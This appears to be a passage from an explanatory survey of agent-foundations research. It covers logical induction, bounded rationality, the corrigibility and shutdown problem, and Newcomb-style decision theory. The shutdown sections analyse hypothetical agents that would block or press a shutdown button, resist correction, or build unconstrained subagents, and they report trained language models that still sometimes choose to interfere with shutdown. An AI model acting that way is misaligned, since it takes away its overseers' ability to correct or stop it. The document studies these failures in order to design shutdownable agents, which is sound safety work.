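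The derivations don't show that only this criterion would work, since a different one might imply the same list. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" to the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved statements.

### Were the requirements fixed beforehand?

Requirements support a model more strongly if nobody chose them to suit it. Most of the requirements in the table began as informal ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, before the model existed, so nobody chose those ideas to suit it. But a theorem needs an exact version of each requirement, and Garrabrant and colleagues wrote many of the exact versions themselves, so they could have chosen versions that suited their model.

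Whether a model meets a requirement can depend on how the requirement is made exact. The obvious exact version of the rule against certainty without proof is that the price of a statement not yet proved never reaches $1, and logical inductors can break it. But they provably keep the price away from $1 in the limit if the statement has no proof at all. Garrabrant and colleagues count the requirement as met, while granting that there is "ample room to disagree" about requirements met only in the limit.

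In other cases the exact version is an improvement. Take calibration, the requirement that things a reasoner calls 50% likely should be true half the time. Imagine a sequence in which the first statement depends on whether one remote digit of π is even, the next 10 all depend on a second digit, the next 100 on a third and the next 1,000 on a fourth. A reasoner who can't calculate the digits should say 50% every time. But if the fourth digit is even, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 statements are true, and the reasoner looks terribly calibrated through no fault of its own. The theorem therefore promises good calibration only where the share of true statements settles down. (Where it keeps swinging, the record merely has to come back near the right figure again and again.)

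Self-trust needed a similar correction, because the intuitive version has exceptions. In that version, a reasoner that learns it will later be 90% sure of something should be at least 90% sure now. One exception is the sentence "next year I will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the reasoner learns that it will give this sentence 90%, it can conclude that the sentence is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a smoothed form of self-trust that allows such exceptions.

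In both cases, working on the model exposed a mistake in the requirement. Finding the mistake is useful, but it makes the requirement a weaker test of the model, because the requirement now depends partly on the model.

### Day 23

The most serious objection is that the guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if you set all its prices on the 23rd day to zero. The same is true if you ruin its prices for the first million years, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited number of days. The result about the digits of π therefore does not constrain the price on any particular day.

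There is no general way to calculate how long one has to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any statement and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the statement were provable. You could then test any statement by searching for a proof while checking its price against these deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If the statement is provable, you eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price converges to a value below $1, so it eventually misses a deadline. This test would decide which statements are provable, which is impossible for theories strong enough to describe computer programs.

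*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related complaint that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The criterion is more convincing as a necessary condition than as a sufficient one. If an efficient program can take money from a reasoner forever at limited risk, the reasoner is missing something that it could have learned. But a reasoner that meets the criterion may still reason very badly for as long as anybody uses it.

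### From beliefs to choices

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't act on them. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain that we can't simply put its probabilities into the expected utility formula, because the formula also needs sound estimates for the actions that the agent doesn't take. Choosing partly at random would solve the problem, but they don't think rationality should require it.

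They start again with an agent that faces a series of choices and learns only the rewards from the options it chooses. In one example, the agent chooses each round between a sure reward of 0.6 and the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory implies only that the agent should calculate the digit. If the digits are unpredictable in practice, the sensible choice is the 0.6.

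Their criterion has two parts. The agent estimates its reward each round, and in the long run these estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. It must also give rival hypotheses a fair test. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended option with a promised reward. If the promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis, and may go on rejecting it only if the total amount by which the rewards in those tests fall short of the promised ones grows without limit.

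Following the hypothesis "take the 0.6 and expect 0.6" always yields the reward it predicts, so the agent's estimate has to rise to at least 0.6. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average. The digits average only 0.5, so the agent has to take the sure reward in nearly every round. If a hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts 0.7, the reward falls short by an average of about 0.2 per test, so the agent has grounds to reject it.

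Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that such agents exist by constructing one that auctions each decision among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that predict too much run out of money. A small allowance lets them bid again occasionally.

The existence proof matters here because standard theory fails the same check. Suppose an agent can take a sure ½, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the ½ and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it is going to take the ½, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it is going to take the other option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the ½. No deterministic agent can therefore do what the theory requires. Under the new criterion,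 the agent takes the sure ½ in nearly every round, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent tries it.

As with logical induction, Oesterheld and colleagues support the criterion by deriving desirable properties from it. For instance, if one option guarantees a certain reward, the agent comes to earn at least that much on average. They also prove that two such agents can settle close to almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. The agents can therefore learn to cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Oesterheld and colleagues find this cooperation attractive, but because the theorem allows so many other outcomes, the criterion alone is little help in predicting what a given pair will do.

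These guarantees also hold only in the limit. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* develops an older approach that avoids this by requiring the best program that a particular machine can run, a standard that applies to real machines with finite time. However, Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such programs are generally hard to design, whereas their auction works for any list of hypotheses that a computer can generate.

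## What does an impossibility theorem teach?

Three of the seventeen requirements for logical induction can't be met together, so no design could meet all seventeen. Each of the three looks reasonable alone. A proof that requirements conflict in this way is called an impossibility theorem, and it usually leaves open which requirement to give up.

A well-studied problem in agent foundations is how to design a powerful AI system that its builders can turn off. They don't want the system to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it, and they want it to do its job well the rest of the time. Preferences that would make an agent behave this way are surprisingly hard to describe.

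### A task worth ten

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent. Its programmers have a shutdown button, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that they will press it before the task is done. The agent can leave the button alone, block it so that nobody can press it, or press it itself. Either kind of interference costs 1 in wasted effort. The best choice depends on what shutdown is worth to the agent:

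| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 20 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 20 = 15 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The agent blocks the button if shutdown is worth 0 and presses it if shutdown is worth 20. It leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 8 and 12. If interfering reduces the agent's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, that range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. A capable agent will presumably find ways to interfere that reduce its utility very little, so the two values need to be almost exactly equal.

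Even exact equality doesn't give the agent a reason to keep shutdown possible. Suppose the wire to the button works loose, and fixing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. With a working button, the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses it, so fixing the wire leaves it with 9.9. With a dead button, it expects 10. The agent therefore leaves the wire loose, even though it doesn't resist shutdown.

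### Five requirements and a failed repair

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They list five requirements for its utility function. The agent should

1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. have no incentive to prevent this,
3. have no incentive to cause it,
4. build other agents only if those obey the button too, and
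5. otherwise pursue the goal its programmers gave it.

The theorem shows that the pattern in the table is general. If an agent can give up resources to change the odds that the shutdown button is pressed, it will do so to lower the odds when the value of shutdown is low enough, and to raise the odds when the value is high enough.

Balancing the two values once doesn't work either, because the value of carrying on changes. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose by shutting down. The balance therefore needs constant adjustment, and Soares and colleagues examine a method they adapt from Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person, so he considered making the AI indifferent instead.

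In the version that Soares and colleagues study, an agent that shuts down on command receives the utility of shutdown plus a correction:

correction = E[value of the goal | no press] − E[value of shutdown | press]

Both expectations depend on what the agent did beforehand. The correction makes a press as good, on average, as no press. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down on command and won't sacrifice anything to change the probability of a press.

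The same theorem causes the problem, because it implies that before a press the agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody would ever press the button. An agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, won't accept even slight inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the correction would fully compensate it for any damage the machines did. *Human Control* (2023) includes this concern in its formal statement of the problem, where a system counts as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too.

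In another example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm and is shut down whenever the coin lands tails.

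Soares and colleagues suggested that perhaps no simple combination of the two utilities could satisfy the five requirements, but they did not prove the requirements inconsistent. They also noted a tension between making successors obey and otherwise pursuing the original goal. A failed attempt doesn't show that a better one would fail too, so to rule out a whole class of designs, someone had to state what the designs have in common.

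### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, does this without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. He starts with an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where the choice affects only the probability of a press. His First Theorem assumes that

- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer,
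- its preferences are transitive,
- it thinks at least one step ahead,
- if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a better chance of X,
- it doesn't mind if probability moves between things it is indifferent between, and
- it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

The theorem shows that such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one. The proof uses the same reasoning as the table, since interfering moves probability from something the agent considers worse to something it considers better.

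An agent with no preference either way would escape. The Second Theorem shows why this is hard to arrange if preferences are complete. In Thornley's example, an agent can run for a short or long time and discover 0 to 5 facts, and for any given running time it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so by transitivity it also prefers it to the short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so there are at most 6 ties and the agent has a preference in at least 30 pairs.

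The Third Theorem shows that a patient agent with complete and transitive preferences will also make sacrifices to get the outcome it prefers. Suppose the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today and, having found 50 today, doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after a day of finding nothing. Then it would rather find nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than find 50 today and shut down. It is willing to give up 50 facts today to avoid shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more. Since patience is part of what makes an agent useful, the most useful agents would make the largest sacrifices.

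These theorems conflict with the wish for a useful agent that leaves the button alone. Anyone who wants to be sure of having such an agent has to make it violate at least one of the premises, and Thornley goes through them looking for one to drop:

| What to give up | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Thinking ahead | The agent would hardly be useful |
| Preferring better chances of what it prefers | It couldn't act sensibly under uncertainty |
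| Not caring about tampering | Training might teach it to avoid only the kinds of tampering it was trained on, or too weakly |
| Preferences that don't depend on what else is on offer | Armstrong's indifferent agents do this, with the failures described above |
| Patience | The agent becomes less useful as it becomes safer |
| Complete preferences | Thornley left this for further work |

Another response is to give up part of what was originally wanted. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving the agent the goal of being shut down and having it do useful work as a means to that end. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut itself down instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might do something terrible to make people press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson think this objection is less serious than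 it looks.

### Giving up completeness

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), drops Completeness by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finder would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in the same amount of time. But like the woman with the egg and the wedding album, it would have a preferential gap between any short run and any long one, so it would lack a preference about all 36 pairs.

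He proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent never pays to make early or late shutdown more likely. Suppose it faces this choice:

| | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% chance, score 4 | 50% chance, score 10 | 7 |
| Interfere | 10% chance, score 3 | 90% chance, score 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximises its expected score interferes with the button. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities of early and late shutdown and adds up the scores. It leaves the button alone because doing so totals 4 + 10 = 14, while interfering totals 3 + 9 = 12. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares this to how you might act if you were certain that nothing you did could change your chance of dying at any moment.

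Whether anyone can train an agent to have such preferences is an empirical question. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, began with very simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can step on a button to delay shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward in game i for collecting a coin worth c is

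λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run. Repeating a length lowers the reward. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long run in its first two games, its reward in the third is multiplied by 0.9 for another long run and by about 1.11 for a short one. An agent without a memory can't alternate deliberately, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

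Cullen and colleagues used this reward to train neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. On a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (an even split), the networks scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. To the researchers' surprise, the networks also collected a larger share of the coins available in their chosen time than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% and 18%.

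The team's later post, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports training two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. On new tasks, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 49%, and Llama's from 79% to 50%. Both models almost never chose the bad runs.

A harder test used 500 gambles like the one in the table above, a kind of choice that the training had not included:

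| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after training | Share of prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, then 30% | 59%, then 0.6% |
| Llama | 42%, then 23% | 53%, then 0% |

Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts on control prompts too. Llama, however, also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying would have raised its score at every run length, so it may have learned a cruder rule. Thornley's theorem concerns agents that never accept a loss in order to interfere, whereas these models still give substantial probability to doing so. The experiments are decent evidence that training can produce this odd pattern of preferences, but much weaker evidence that a powerful agent would leave a real shutdown button alone.

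Giving up a premise also has drawbacks. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent of this kind will choose a short run half the time, however much more it could achieve in a long one. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, it collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. The problem of successors also remains. In a reply under the post, one of the team grants that the preferences alone don't rule out the agent building subagents, though he expects that copies of the agent would share its neutrality and that it wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

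### Trusting a successor

A different impossibility arises for an agent that wants to be certain about its successors. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that would follow the same rule with the same system. The agent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it would like to argue that the successor's actions will all be safe because T will have proved each of them safe. This argument requires T to prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".

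In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it also proves P. This follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and we add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P. This is equivalent to proving its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged system is inconsistent. Since adding the assumption that P is false makes T inconsistent, T proves P.

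If the agent's formal system T could prove that every action it proves safe is in fact safe, it would prove every action safe, including the lethal ones. The agent could still trust a successor that used a weaker system, but each generation could then prove less than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle for self-modifying AI in 2013.

People hire accountants without proof that every sum will be right, and an agent can likewise ask only for a high probability of safety, which Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors come to trust their own later beliefs, in a smoothed form. This result concerns beliefs and holds only in the limit, so it isn't yet a theory of when to build a successor. But it does show that the obstacle depends on demanding proof, and that an agent that reasons with probabilities can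 avoid it.

### Why bad news travels further

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. Their proof covers even policies that no computer could run, so it also applies to every deterministic policy that a computer can run, for the same range of environments. Their positive result does not carry over to computable agents in this way, because the weakly optimal agent they constructed is uncomputable.

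If no agent in a class can do something, no agent in a smaller class inside it can either, but an agent that exists in the larger class may be missing from the smaller one. Negative results therefore carry over to real agents more reliably than existence results when an idealisation makes the class of agents larger, as removing limits on time and memory does. Requiring consistency makes the class smaller. Thornley's theorems about complete and transitive preferences do not apply to a language model whose choices sometimes go round in a circle, and such a model may or may not resist shutdown. It would take a separate proof to show that an agent that almost satisfies the premises behaves almost as the theorems predict.

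A negative result may also fail to carry over because the model left out something that matters. Thorstad's dog prefers eating what he finds on a walk to leaving it, yet he drops it when asked. Similarly, a request to shut down may change what an agent believes. Suppose the agent with the task worth 10 takes the request as a sign that carrying on has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −100. Carrying on is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent prefers shutdown even if shutdown is worth nothing. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would also mind tampering with the button after such a request, which would violate one of the First Theorem's premises.

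This works only if the agent cares about the right things. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that aims to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers plan to correct it by telling it they are unhappy. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. Thornley doubts that anyone could currently verify that an agent's aversion to tampering is general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes disobeys is a long way from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about what training will produce, which the theorems take as given.

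## Can thought experiments decide between theories of rational choice?

A theorem can't settle a dispute about its own premises, so decision theorists often turn to imagined cases, such as the one about the woman with the egg and the wedding album. They have argued about another, Newcomb's problem, since the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

### A predictor and two boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe the problem like this. A woman stands in front of a clear box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already guessed what she will do, and has left. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it guessed that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

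Suppose that each dollar is worth one unit of utility. If she uses the probability of each outcome given what she does, the expected utilities are

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

so she should take one box. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory (EDT), whose followers choose the action that they would be happiest to learn they had taken.

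Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) object that the money is already in the box or it isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities in the calculation should depend on what an act causes, and not merely on what it is evidence for. Let q be her probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing she does now can change q, so the expected utilities are

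one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is better by 1,000 whatever q is.

The two theories would still conflict if the predictor were much less accurate. Under EDT, taking one box is better whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that no real-life situation proposed so far is a genuine Newcomb problem, but *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes versions that someone could set up.

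Brian Skyrms's 1980 smoking lesion problem makes EDT look worse. In the problem, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. A woman who doesn't know whether she has the lesion would gain 1,000 from smoking and 1,000,000 from not dying of cancer. A causal decision theorist smokes, because smoking can't harm her.

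Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then 10.8% of smokers escape the cancer, compared with 89.2% of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is worth 109,000 and refraining is worth 892,000, so she gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her health. Some evidential theorists reply that she can feel her own craving, so she already has the bad news and smoking would give her no further evidence. But that version of EDT also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

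### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares think the best agent would take one box and smoke. They point out that even a follower of CDT treats the two cases differently if she can commit herself early enough. Before the prediction, she would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill that box. She would refuse a contract not to smoke, because signing wouldn't remove the lesion.

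Their explanation is that the predictor reasons about her decision and the lesion does not. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with a good model of the woman goes through the same reasoning as she does when she decides. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If the output is "one box", the predictor has probably filled the box, so she takes one. Whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on the function's output, so she smokes.

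In each of these two cases, FDT agrees with one of its rivals. It disagrees with both if the opaque box is made transparent, so that the woman can see whether the million is there. If she sees it, CDT implies that she should take both boxes, and so does EDT, because her choice no longer gives her evidence about the money. FDT still implies that she should take one box and leave $1,000 behind, because if her decision function output "both", the box would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say this "may look strange, but it works".

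Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that nobody has explained how to do the calculation. If the woman's function in fact has the output "one box", then supposing that it had the output "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood, including that the box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is an open problem. (It is closely related to the question "what if this theorem were false?", which logical inductors may not be able to answer sensibly either.)

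MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, adds that most predictors would not need a model of the agent. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor just asks where she comes from. Nobody has then worked out her decision function, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. Yet most people who favour one box in the original case do so for reasons that do not depend on the predictor running a simulation.

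### Who ends up richer?

The most popular argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same argument for FDT. Its followers get more money than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, and more than followers of CDT or EDT when the boxes are transparent. They also do better than followers of EDT in the smoking lesion problem.

Causal decision theorists usually answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Someone could also invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that would not be a good reason to start choosing that way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor rewards a particular way of deciding, while Newcomb's predictor cares only about what people will do, so anyone can get the million by being predictably willing to take one box.

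The reply is fair, but the argument still needs a way to measure who does better. With transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the results depend on which people we compare:

| Who is in the comparison | Those who always take one box | Those who always take both |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays | $990,000 on average | $11,000 on average |
| Only people who see a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
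| Only people who see an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

Schwarz prefers to compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it, and CDT does better by that measure. He admits that he can't prove his measure is the right one. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop the theory of bounded inductive rationality, has argued that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories and that settling on one is probably as hard as settling on a theory.

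The smoking lesion problem shows why. If we compare everyone who smokes with everyone who refrains, as in the top row of the table, those who refrain do far better, by 892,000 to 109,000. Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclude that refraining is rational, because they assume that a woman's risk of cancer is the same whichever she chooses, which puts smoking 1,000 ahead. That seems sensible, but it means they hold the lesion fixed while letting the prediction vary with the choice. A causal decision theorist would hold both fixed, and an evidential one would let both vary. The measure favours FDT because it already includes the distinction FDT draws.

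Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem itself. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, since the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

Schwarz also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make people miserable. A man is certain that having children would ruin his life. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So he follows FDT and has children. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is inconsistent because each father needs a father who reasoned the same way, without end. Schwarz replied that the case is possible because he meant only that there was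 a significant probability that the father would choose the same.

A simulation can't supply a neutral measure either. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had the three theories compete in simulated evolution and argues that FDT could be superior across a range of problems. But the programmer has to choose which problems the agents meet and how well others can predict them, and agents that take one box will do well only if there are enough good predictors.

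The argument from outcomes is stronger where an agent could have kept her money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average. Suppose a seller offers two sealed boxes at $10 each, and a customer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $30 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $30, so she must give one of them at least a 50% chance of being full. Under CDT that box is worth $15 or more, so she buys it. But because the seller predicts correctly 75% of the time, the box she buys is full only 25% of the time. It contains $7.50 on average, so she loses an average of $2.50.

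The buyer can't complain that the seller rewards irrational people, because he was willing to let her walk away. A determined causal decision theorist can still say that the purchase was a good bet, given what she believed about the boxes. But she can foresee that bets like this will lose money, so this defence is harder to accept than the one in Newcomb's problem.

### A note from a dead predictor

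In Bomb, MacAskill's best-known case against FDT, a woman must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right one is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor ran a simulation of her, put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one, and left a note saying that she would take the right box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what she did.

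CDT and EDT both imply that she should pay the $100. FDT implies that she should take the bomb, because if her decision function output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

Abram Demski replied in the comments that we should judge her policy by its expected utility before she sees the boxes. If burning to death is as bad as losing a trillion dollars, always going left has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar, while always going right costs her $100 almost every time. Demski thinks this calculation is appropriate because the problem's description includes the predictor's error rate. He holds that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents would come to be in it.

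MacAskill had objected to an earlier version of this idea. He argued that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since discovered that she prefers hummus, should obviously order hummus. Demski answers that the policy with the highest expected utility beforehand is to order whichever she turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich objection, but in Bomb the best policy beforehand still requires the agent to burn.

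Another commenter pointed out that the story doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw a bomb too, the woman can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking the left box would be harmless and would save the real woman $100. Someone who cares equally about herself and her copies might take the left box because an error is so unlikely, whereas someone who cares only about herself would not. People who disagree about Bomb may therefore be picturing different cases.

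MacAskill accepts that a disposition to go left could be useful. He distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the procedure a person should follow. In chess, for example, the aim is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules of thumb about queens and rooks. A causal decision theorist can therefore say both that it is best to be the sort of person who goes left and that going left is a terrible mistake once the bomb is in front of you. MacAskill says the best procedure depends on the world, and that nobody would want their child to follow FDT if people burned its followers at the stake.

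Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail. Someone known to follow FDT will refuse to pay a blackmailer, so fewer people will try to blackmail him. An engineer could get the same benefit by building an agent that follows CDT but is so proud that it would rather be ruined than pay.

This dispute is partly about definitions. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* argues that theories of rationality are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A reader replied that anyone can win the argument by choosing a definition that suits them. But the disagreement isn't entirely verbal, because the woman facing the bomb has to pick a box however rationality is defined.

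### Adjusting principles to cases

Philosophers have a standard account of how to use cases like these. In 1955 Nelson Goodman argued that the rules of logic are justified by their agreement with the inferences we accept, and those inferences by their agreement with the rules. We drop a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in 1971 and called the result reflective equilibrium. Savage did something like this when he reversed his answer to Allais.

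The cases so far give anyone who tries the method plenty to adjust:

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Bomb | Pay $100 | Pay $100 | Take the bomb |

Suppose someone feels sure that people should take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke, and pay the $100. Each theory agrees with exactly two of these three judgments. She could keep the causal principle and decide that she was wrong to feel she could influence the money. She could keep FDT and decide that its answer in Bomb seems absurd only because nobody can imagine a one in a trillion trillion chance. Or she could look for a new theory, as Kment does in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. He thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and that other cases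 support EDT, so he proposes an account meant to get them all right.

Reflective equilibrium doesn't tell a theorist which judgment to give up when her judgments conflict. That depends on how strongly she holds each one, so two careful theorists can end up with different but consistent theories. Richard Brandt made a more basic objection, that making judgments agree is no use unless some of them were credible to begin with, since fiction can be consistent too.

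In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave a real example of a false principle that agrees with people's practice. Many gamblers believe that a number is more likely to come up if it hasn't done so for a while, and they bet accordingly. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that people should also take into account everything else they know, including probability theory, which exposes the gamblers' mistake. This reply answers the gambling case well, but it helps less with Newcomb's problem, where the rival theorists accept the same probability theory and agree about how the money got into the box.

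### How philosophers and other people answer

If judgments about cases are evidence, it matters how many people share them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers. On Newcomb's problem, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered favoured taking both boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and 31% gave some other response. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The same survey found that 49% of philosophers favour intuition-based methods and 29% are against them, so there is also no consensus on how much such judgments count.

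Specialists agree with one another more. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. If specialists see the issue more clearly than others, this is evidence for taking both. But people who find causal reasoning compelling may be more likely to become decision theorists, and their teachers may then reinforce the view. Nobody has a record of correct answers to Newcomb's problem that would demonstrate expertise, as predicting eclipses does for astronomers.

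One-boxing long seemed the natural answer among the general public. In 1974, 483 of the 652 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in about the problem chose one box, as did 17 of 19 people in a 1979 experiment and 26 of 40 in 1992. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer studies in which a machine predicts whether a game-show contestant will refuse $1,000. In one, 84 of 99 people refused the money, which is equivalent to taking one box, but in the other, 61 of 92 took the money.

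The researchers changed only three things. They added a sentence saying that the machine collects its information before the show, asked comprehension questions about what happens when the machine is wrong as well as when it is right, and recruited people through a different website. Both samples were small because most participants failed the comprehension and attention checks.

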